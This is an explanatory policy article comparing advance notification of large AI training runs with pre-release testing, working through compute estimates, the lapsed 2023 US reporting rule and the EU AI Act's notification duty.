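# Advance notification of large AI training runs compared with testing before release

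## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A developer makes one through a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines and tests the model, and usually uses it internally before releasing it to customers. Governments have tried two main ways of learning about such models before the public does. Under advance notification, the developer reports a large training run that it plans or has begun. In pre-release testing, a government or another outside body examines the finished or nearly finished model. The choice between them depends largely on when a government can first learn that a more capable model is coming, and what it can learn at that point.

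A developer can generally state the size of a run weeks or months before anyone can measure what the resulting model can do. The stages in between are fairly well understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists them in order and warns that they often overlap. Leading companies publish little about their runs, so the best-documented example comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute released six models with their training logs. The largest is small by frontier standards, but the order of work is the same.

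### Chips, power and the plan

Developers first need chips and electricity, which are the hardest part of the process to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres by measuring their cooling equipment in satellite images and checking the result against permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for sites to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about the demand of a million US homes. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site that now has the most computing capacity, holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

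Satellite images do not show what the chips are for. The same building may run experiments, train a new model or serve existing customers, and its owner may not be its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, for example, and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user of a large site in Nebraska, but marks the entry "speculative". At this stage, chip sellers, permitting offices and outside observers can all estimate the largest training run a site could support, but they learn nothing about any particular model.

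Next the developer plans the run. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, uses so much computing that mistakes are expensive, so developers settle the main choices beforehand through small experiments. The K2-Horizon team used smaller models to fit a rule for the learning rate (how strongly each step changes the model), and chose its mix of data by predicting test scores for the full-size run. Before the run starts, the developer therefore knows how many parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) the model will have and how many tokens (fragments of text) it will learn from.

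Those two numbers give the training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations that a computer must perform to train a model. An operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step. For language models the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six.

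Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, so only those count in the compute estimate. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters, of which 23.6 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1×10^24, operations. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.4×10^25, sixteen times too much.

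That error would have legal consequences, because some laws impose duties when training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the US reporting rule of 2023. The K2-Horizon model is well under both by the correct figure, but the mistaken figure puts it over the European threshold.

Outsiders rarely have the figures needed for this calculation. When a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI rates its estimate as speculative, meaning that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reporting, is in this category. An error that large would exceed the tenfold gap between the two thresholds. Before the run begins, only the developer and anyone it chooses or is obliged to tell know its planned size. If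 the developer rents its chips, the company supplying them knows how much capacity the developer has booked. At this stage, even the developer can only forecast the model's abilities, because the model does not exist yet.

### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and other data. A hypothetical developer with 500,000 chips, each doing about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, could do about 2×10^20 operations a second in total. At that rate, the training run would pass 10^25 operations after about 14 hours, 10^26 after about 6 days and 10^27 after about 58 days.

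The number of chips is realistic, at less than half the capacity of Colossus 2 if the chips are H100s. The speed is that of an older chip. Meta's engineers reported 380 to 430 trillion useful operations a second per H100 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8,192 to 16,384 chips at work, and 4×10^14 sits in the middle of that range. But the H100 had fallen below ten percent of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. On the company's own benchmark page, NVIDIA's *Performance*, the slowest pre-training result for any of the newer chips is 5.7×10^14, and most are far higher. NVIDIA reports 1.648×10^15 for its GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model. The same 500,000-chip run at three speeds looks like this:

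| Useful operations per second, per chip | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 (H100, as used for Llama 3) | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 8.2×10^14 (H100, Nvidia's best current benchmark) | 6.8 hours | 2.8 days | 28 days |
| 1.65×10^15 (GB300, Nvidia benchmark) | 3.4 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days |

The lower two rows are probably optimistic. Nvidia got the GB300 result on 256 chips and the H100 result on 1,024, and a cluster hundreds of times larger will lose more time to communication and faults. Both benchmarks also use 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that every operation count the same whatever its precision, so a run at lower precision reaches a given threshold sooner.

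A cluster of this size reaches 10^25 operations on the day the run starts, so it hardly matters whether the law requires a report at the start or when the run crosses that threshold. A smaller developer can reach the threshold much later. With 10,000 chips at the slower speed, this takes about 29 days, and a run that ends just above the threshold crosses it only at the end.

Faster chips do not necessarily shorten training runs, because developers can use the extra speed to train larger models. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and do as well. The estimate is uncertain (its 90% interval is 6 to 14 months), but it puts a rough upper limit on how long pre-training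 can last after a developer reports its start.

A developer learns more about a model as it trains. The K2-Horizon team saved a copy about every 250 steps and usually kept the one from every 5,000th step for evaluation. The largest model trained for 450,000 steps. These copies show progress, though the team cautions in its report against comparing them directly with other companies' finished models. Runs also depart from the plan, so a completion date given at the start is an estimate. In this run, the team changed the data mix about halfway through, and the engineers or their monitoring software returned the model to an earlier copy 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the error rate. People outside the company can observe very little during a run, though the owner of the chips may notice that a great many of them are busy on one job.

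Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for successful ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. For the largest K2-Horizon model, post-training took 13.3 days of computing, excluding pauses between steps, and 4.7 of those days went to reinforcement learning.

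Developers continue to use training compute after pre-training ends. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces its own answers and then learns from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter per token for this, compared with six in pre-training, because it adds one forward pass to generate an answer and another for a reference copy of the model to score it. While EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy writers. Developers now rely much more on later stages. A report filed before the run that covers only pre-training therefore leaves out a growing part of the work, including much of what shapes the model's skills. The developer's own staff can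 measure something close to the abilities that users will meet only towards the end of post-training.

### Internal use, outside testing and release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. It can start as soon as a version is good enough to help, and outsiders may never be told. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) says that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through such a period, though even specialists have to infer this. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Employees at this stage know a good deal about what the model can do, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as an area where the public and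 officials know especially little.

Outside testing is usually the first chance for anyone beyond the company to measure the model. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this testing, as do private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They need access that ordinary customers lack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy proposal, discusses structured access to the model and perhaps to its weights (its trained parameters), and notes that evaluations could run during training as well as after it. Testers can learn whether the model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which cannot be determined from the amount of training compute. Their findings are limited by their access and time, and may come after the company's own engineers have used the model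 for weeks.

Some developers then offer the model to selected customers before everyone else. This limited release lets more people try the model on real work while the developer can still watch how they use it and withdraw access. After general release, anyone can examine the model through the developer's servers or, if the developer publishes the weights, on their own machines. The developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement.

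### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between the day a government learns of a model and the event it must prepare for. That event depends on the danger. For misuse by the public, it is the model's public release. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse it. It adds that testing before release does little about either danger. For these dangers, warning time ends at the first internal deployment at the latest, and the risk of theft begins even earlier, once there are weights worth stealing.

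The 58-day run shows how much the warning a government gets can differ between the two measures. Assuming post-training takes two weeks, internal use begins the day it ends, outside testers receive the model two weeks later, and the public gets it four weeks after that, a government that hears of the run on its first day has 72 days of warning before internal use and 114 before release. If it first hears of the model when the testers receive it, it has 28 days of warning before release and none before internal use, which began two weeks earlier. If the developer had the faster GB300 chips and everything else stayed the same, notice on the first day would give only 28 days before internal use and 70 before release, while notice when the testers receive the model would still give 28 days before release.

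## The case for early notice, and the US reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

A developer knows the planned size of a training run in advance and could report it to the government months before the computation starts. Researchers proposed several such reporting duties in 2023 and 2024. In the United States, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report planned training runs to the federal government. The order lasted less than fifteen months. It led to one mandatory survey of AI companies and to a proposed rule on quarterly reports that never took effect.

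### Why tell a government before the model exists

In July 2023, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly pointed out in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that officials knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. "The public lacks a way to know who is building even more powerful models," they wrote. Their complaint was partly about legitimacy. In their view, executives who answer to shareholders, however careful, should not be the only ones to decide how fast to release such a technology or which tests it should pass first.

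Training compute suits early reporting because a developer has to work out the size of a frontier training run before there is a model to test. A duty to report test results is easier to avoid, because a developer can decline to run a test, such as one for biological weapons. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

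A duty set at the right level would also affect very few companies. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the US reporting scheme, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms (Federal Register, 2024).

Early notice would also give officials time to act. Kolt and colleagues expect that reliable and timely information would help policymakers obtain the resources they need, and that national security experts who receive a worrying report could propose further tests. They cite the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models, as a case of regulators caught off guard. Early notice is particularly useful for security, because a government can ask how a developer guards its networks and data centres before there are any model weights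 to steal.

### Registries and reporting schemes

Some proposals in this family, such as the registry that Hadfield and colleagues described, would not give a government notice before training. Developers of models above a set size and capability would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence to a secure government office, possibly in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department. They would not hand over the model or the training data itself. The threshold would be slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, so the registry would have started almost empty and grown as developers built larger models.

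The scheme would have made it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Customers would therefore have had a reason to ask for proof of registration, which would have spared the government some enforcement work. Because the requirement was so light, companies that evaded it would have stood out as worth investigating. The scheme was meant to help governments find out who was training large models, but the ban would have guaranteed notice only before a model was used. A developer could have trained its model first and registered it just before release, and it could hardly have listed the "known capabilities" of a model that did not exist yet.

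The next year, *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposed a fuller version of the idea, which would explicitly require developers to report before public deployment. National databases of frontier models would hold safety-relevant and commercial information about each model and its deployers. Hadfield was a co-author, and the paper credits Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators.

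Kolt and colleagues came closer to proposing advance notification. They list "information on current and upcoming training runs" among the things developers should report, which covers the model's architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. Their appendix on cybersecurity adds the training hardware, the cloud providers and the physical locations of the data centres. Most of this is settled before a run begins. Only governments would receive the information on training runs, because it is commercially sensitive. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own.

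Kolt and colleagues do not, however, settle when reports should be due. They raise the options of a set number of days before or after deployment, or the point when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, and say only that a working scheme needs clear answers. They also doubt that governments are ready to receive the reports. A recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the authority to act and be impartial, and they describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop.

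| Proposal or measure | When the developer would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | In time to register before anyone deploys or uses the model | A secure government registry |
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public deployment | A national registry |
| Kolt and colleagues | Covers upcoming runs, but with no fixed date | Government only, for details of training |
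| Executive Order 14110 | When training is planned or under way | The US federal government |

### What experts thought in 2023

The clearest evidence of support for reporting before training comes from a survey of specialists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked them how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. Of 51 respondents, 40 (78.4%) agreed that companies should register upcoming training runs above a certain size with an appropriate state actor, and five (9.8%) disagreed. Slightly fewer, 37, agreed that companies should notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model.

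| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Mean, all | Mean, AI company staff | Mean, academics | Mean, civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits before deployment | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Assess risks before training | 94.1% | 5.9% | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Register large upcoming runs with a state actor | 78.4% | 9.8% | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
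| Notify a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

A large majority supported registration, but respondents agreed more strongly with almost every other statement on the list, and registration had the lowest mean score of any statement about development. Respondents agreed much more strongly that companies should assess risks before training than that companies should notify a government beforehand. Schuett and colleagues speculate that people were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the statement deliberately left open. Company staff supported both forms of notice to a state less than academics did, but the differences were not statistically significant in this small sample.

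The survey asked what companies should do, not what the law should require, so a respondent could consider registering a run good practice and still oppose a legal duty to do it. The researchers also hand-picked the 92 people they invited, mostly for their work on AI safety and governance, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider field, or the companies as institutions, think.

The same names also recur across this literature. Hadfield co-wrote the registry proposal, the responsible reporting paper and *AI Model Registries*, and is listed as a survey respondent. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim worked on both the survey and the responsible reporting paper. These works are probably best read as one proposal that a fairly small circle developed over a year, not as several independent endorsements. The circle did include people from industry, since two of the responsible reporting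 paper's authors were at Google DeepMind and Noam Kolt did his work on the paper there.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or had shown an intent to. A dual-use foundation model, as the order defined it, was a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies had to provide information continually on three subjects:

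- any ongoing or planned training, including the physical and digital protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on certain dangers, including whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could replicate itself.

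The order combined advance notification with reports on testing. It didn't require companies to give their models to the government for testing, and section 4.2 didn't require them to wait for permission before training or release.

The definition of a dual-use model was hard to apply to planned runs, because it depended on abilities that no one can measure before training. The order therefore based the duty on the amount of computation. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA or protein sequences) with more than 10^23. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster (a large group of linked chips) with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing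 power.

The cluster threshold fits the one for training runs reasonably well. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster duty therefore covered clusters that could complete a reportable run within weeks. A developer could avoid reporting its cluster by doing the same run on a smaller one over a longer time, but it would still have to report the run.

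The biological threshold covers much smaller developers. A team with 100 H100 chips, running at the per-chip speed of Llama 3's training, would pass the threshold of 10^23 operations in about 29 days. A small company or a well-funded university group could do this. The argument that early notice concerns only a few very rich companies therefore holds for general-purpose models but is much weaker for biological ones.

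Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The notice would have come from the owner of the chips instead of the developer. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, while the duties on American developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president take steps to ensure that US industry can supply the national defence.

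### The survey of January 2024 and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to its later notice in the Federal Register, the survey collected information on the subjects listed in section 4.2. The survey is the only part of the scheme that BIS is known to have carried out.

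BIS published its proposal for a permanent system on 11 September 2024 and invited comments until 11 October. The proposal would have added a section, 702.7, to the BIS regulations on industrial surveys. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions covering at least the subjects in the executive order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

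The proposal changed some of the technical conditions.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: maximum speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, not counting gains from sparsity (skipping zeros) |
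| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster: location | All in one data centre | No such condition |

The proposal's definition of training included pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, so it would have covered the growing share of compute that developers now spend after pre-training. But it didn't say whether to add the stages together. A company that used 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold if it counted them as one run, but not if it counted them as two.

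The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and to anyone in the United States. A foreign company training abroad on its own chips would not have had to report.

### How much notice the rule would have given

Reports were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Section 702.7 covered activities planned in the six months after the notification, and gave the example that a report due on 15 April should include everything planned until 15 October. If a company settles its plans well in advance, a run starting on 15 October first appears in the April report, six months ahead, while a run starting a day later first appears in the July report, three months ahead. The text of the regulation therefore implies three to six months of notice, with an average of about four and a half if start dates are spread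 evenly over the year.

BIS's introduction to the rule differs slightly, describing reports on activity planned "in the six months following the quarter". On this reading, the April report covers 1 April to 30 September, although BIS receives it two weeks into that period. Each window closes about two weeks earlier, and the notice falls to between 2.5 and 5.5 months.

| Reading | Period the April report covers | Longest notice | Shortest notice |
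|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702.7 | 15 April to 15 October | 6 months (run starts 15 October, first reported 15 April) | 3 months (run starts 16 October, first reported 15 July) |
| Introduction to the rule | 1 April to 30 September | 5.5 months (run starts 30 September, first reported 15 April) | 2.5 months (run starts 1 October, first reported 15 July) |

The figures from section 702.7 are the better guide, because the regulation would have bound companies and the introduction only explains it. Both rows assume that the company knows its plans at least six months ahead, and that assumption matters more than the two-week gap.

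If it doesn't, the government may get no advance notice. A company that decided on a run on 20 April, five days after a reporting date, and started it on 10 May would not have to report it to BIS until 15 July. If the run took 58 days, as in the earlier example, pre-training would finish on 7 July, eight days before the government heard of it. If post-training then took two weeks, BIS would have six days' notice before the company could start using the model internally.

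This could happen even if a company acted in good faith. Developers may choose the final size of a run late, after their small experiments are done. The proposed rule did not say how firm an intention had to be before it counted as a plan, so a cautious company might report every run it was considering while another reported only those its management had approved. A duty to notify BIS a fixed number of days before starting any large run would have closed most of this gap, but it would have given up the regular schedule that BIS thought would make planning easier for companies.

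The first email would also have contained very little, because it only had to identify the planned activity. Details of security and testing would have come in the answers to BIS's questions, which were due within 30 days of BIS sending them, and the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send them. If BIS sent its questions on the day it received a notification, it could expect those details about two to five months before the run. Any delay by BIS would have shortened that time. Section 702.7 also didn't provide for passing notifications on to the government's own model testers, who worked in a different part of the Commerce Department at the time and would have needed to hear about a run early to prepare tests for it.

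### Whether the Defense Production Act covered any of this

The main legal objection was that the Biden administration had stretched a law about military supply to cover AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, noted that the order addressed broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Critics argued that if the real aim was to protect the public from AI in general, Congress should have passed a law for that purpose.

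BIS answered in its Federal Register notice that the Act allows the president to require reports and obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and directly related activities as well as weapons production. On this reading, a survey of companies building an important technology is an ordinary use of the power. BIS added that it already surveys other industries about employment, supply chains and production.

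In the practical part, BIS explained why general-purpose AI mattered to the armed forces and their suppliers. Makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI, and BIS expected the largest models to improve their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, how reliable the models were and how well their owners protected them from attack. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry in case hostile states or groups used the models, which is why it asked about biological weapons and self-replication.

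This is a fairly convincing case for asking who has the chips and how they secure the weights. A defence supplier that builds a product around a model needs to know that the model will be available and that nobody has tampered with it. The case is weaker for red-team results on, for example, influencing events or self-replication. BIS argued that such results would show whether the defence industry needed new investment to counter these dangers, but that reasoning could justify requiring a report on almost any risk to society. Unlike a typical industrial survey, the rule also covered a company's plans and applied for as long as the company kept training large models.

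The Act did let the government move quickly. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested that existing laws might allow registration to begin without new legislation, and BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. Congress would almost certainly have taken longer. But the reporting scheme depended on an instruction from one president, and the next could withdraw it on his own.

### Burden and confidentiality

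BIS estimated that companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to report, the top of BIS's range, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. That is a trivial amount of work for a company running tens of thousands of chips for weeks. If fewer companies had to report, each would spend more time, but companies this wealthy could still easily staff the work.

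A more serious worry was that a fixed threshold would extend the burden to more companies each year as computing became cheaper. BIS said it expected the number of companies to grow, but that the Secretary of Commerce would update the thresholds, which could limit the growth. In its notice proposing the rule, BIS said that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded the computing used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use, so the rule was aimed mainly at models that companies had not yet built.

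Confidentiality was the harder problem. Kolt and colleagues list the exposure of trade secrets among the main obstacles to any reporting scheme, along with damage to a company's reputation, greater legal liability and the fear that competitors will not report. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It said the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing what companies submit, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

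That protects companies against publication, but not against theft. Files describing every large American training run, the locations of the clusters and the security around the weights would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, which is why Hadfield and colleagues had insisted on a highly secure registry. Under the proposal, a company would have announced its planned runs by email and sent more detailed answers later, using a method prescribed by BIS. The email would have contained the less sensitive information, but the date and size of a planned run would still have been useful to a competitor or a foreign government.

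### Revocation

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS had not made its rule final by then, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report under it. Even if BIS had finalized the rule soon after comments closed in October, the first reports would probably have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation.

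The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the underlying law. The proposed rule also cited the Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegates the Act's powers to the Commerce Department. A later administration could presumably send out another survey on the same basis, and would face the same dispute about whether the Act authorizes it.

Almost nothing is publicly known about what the survey of January 2024 found. BIS had the answers when it wrote its September notice, but it named no respondents and described no planned runs. The only figure it gave for the size of the industry was a range of zero to 15 companies, and it cited public research by Epoch AI, not the survey, to support its statement about the threshold. Secrecy was part of the arrangement with the companies, but it means that outsiders can't tell whether BIS learned of any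 model earlier than it otherwise would have, or whether anyone in government used the information. The survey shows that a government can demand such reports within three months of deciding to, but it provides no public evidence on whether they worked as a warning.

Federal policy has since shifted its focus from training to release. An order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. It also forbids agencies to impose licensing (Defense One, 2026).

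## The European Union's notification duty

The European Union's reporting duty began about six months after the American one ended. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that plans to offer a general-purpose model in the EU has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows that training will take more than 10^25 operations. The notices go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The duty is part of the AI Act, a 2024 law, so a new head of the Commission could not cancel it on taking office, as President Trump did with the US order.

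### How Articles 51 and 52 work

Article 51 creates a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is presumed to be that capable if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total, a test that can be applied before training. The Commission can adjust the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law.

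Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still has this wording.

Lawmakers justified the early notice in recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. According to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Notice helps the AI Office anticipate new models and lets developers start talking to it early. Lawmakers thought early notice especially important for models whose weights will be published, because compliance may be harder to ensure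 after publication.

The notice can be very short. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list in particular the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. For the 58-day example run, the notice could consist of the figure 1.0×10^27 and a page on method. The guidelines do not require the dates of the run, the location of the chips or the security around them, which the US scheme would have covered through follow-up questions.

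A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and does not belong in the category, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model harmless. A better argument is that the model is well behind the state of the art, which the developer can support with test scores or forecasts from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers who object to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques, so a developer that disputes the classification tells the Commission far more about its model than one that accepts it.

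A developer's objection does not suspend the extra duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end on the day it says so. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model itself when the developer has failed to notify, or when a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt a designation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation based on equivalent capabilities.

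Designation is useful for catching dangerous models that took little computing to train, but it will rarely give early warning, because most of the criteria can be assessed only once a model exists. One of them, the number of users, can be assessed only once people are using the model.

### Which computation counts

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply the rule to the main cases as follows.

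| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new model starts from or combines | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
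| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

The EU requires developers to add up the operations used in different stages of training, a point the US proposal of 2024 left open. For example, a developer that uses 8×10^24 operations for pre-training and 4×10^24 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.2×10^25 and must notify.

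Developers should estimate their compute use before the large pre-training run starts. They can choose their own method, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. A developer could therefore estimate 8×10^24 operations in good faith and end up using 1.04×10^25. A developer whose estimate is below the 10^25 threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected use, during training and afterwards, and notify if the total is going to pass the threshold.

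The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, however much its developer trains it later. This suits continuing duties such as risk assessment, but it limits what the Commission can learn from a notification. A developer that has already notified the Commission of a model seems to have no duty under Article 52 to do so again after adding a large round of reinforcement learning, even if the model's abilities improve sharply.

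A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, that is 3.3×10^26, which few companies could afford. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifying company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission itself.

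A modifier can also bring a smaller model above the threshold. A company that started from the weights of the largest K2-Horizon model (2.1×10^24 operations) and added 8×10^24 operations would have to count both. The total of 1.01×10^25 would require a notice.

### When the two weeks begin

Suppose the 58-day run starts on 1 March 2027. Under the earlier assumptions, internal use begins on 12 May and public release on 23 June. The cluster passes 10^25 operations on the first day. If the two weeks begin then, the notice is due by 15 March.

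But the developer knew long before March that it would pass the threshold. If it decided the size of the run and reserved the chips on 1 January, and the two weeks begin then, it must give notice by 15 January, 45 days before the run starts.

| What starts the two weeks | Last day for notice | Days before internal use | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer settles the plan on 1 January | 15 January | 117 | 159 |
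| Developer first estimates its compute on 1 March | 15 March | 58 | 100 |
| Run passes 10^25 operations on 1 March | 15 March | 58 | 100 |

The words "becomes known" therefore make notification due 59 days earlier in this example, provided the developer knew in January that it would reach the threshold. A developer that delayed its estimate until the morning of the run would gain as much time as one that waited until it reached the threshold.

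The Commission's position is that the duty to notify can arise before a model reaches the threshold. Under its guidelines, a developer should notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold, a standard well short of certainty. This position is clearest in the transitional rule for August 2025, under which the Commission expected notices within two weeks from developers who had trained, were training or were only "planning on training" a model with systemic risk for the EU market.

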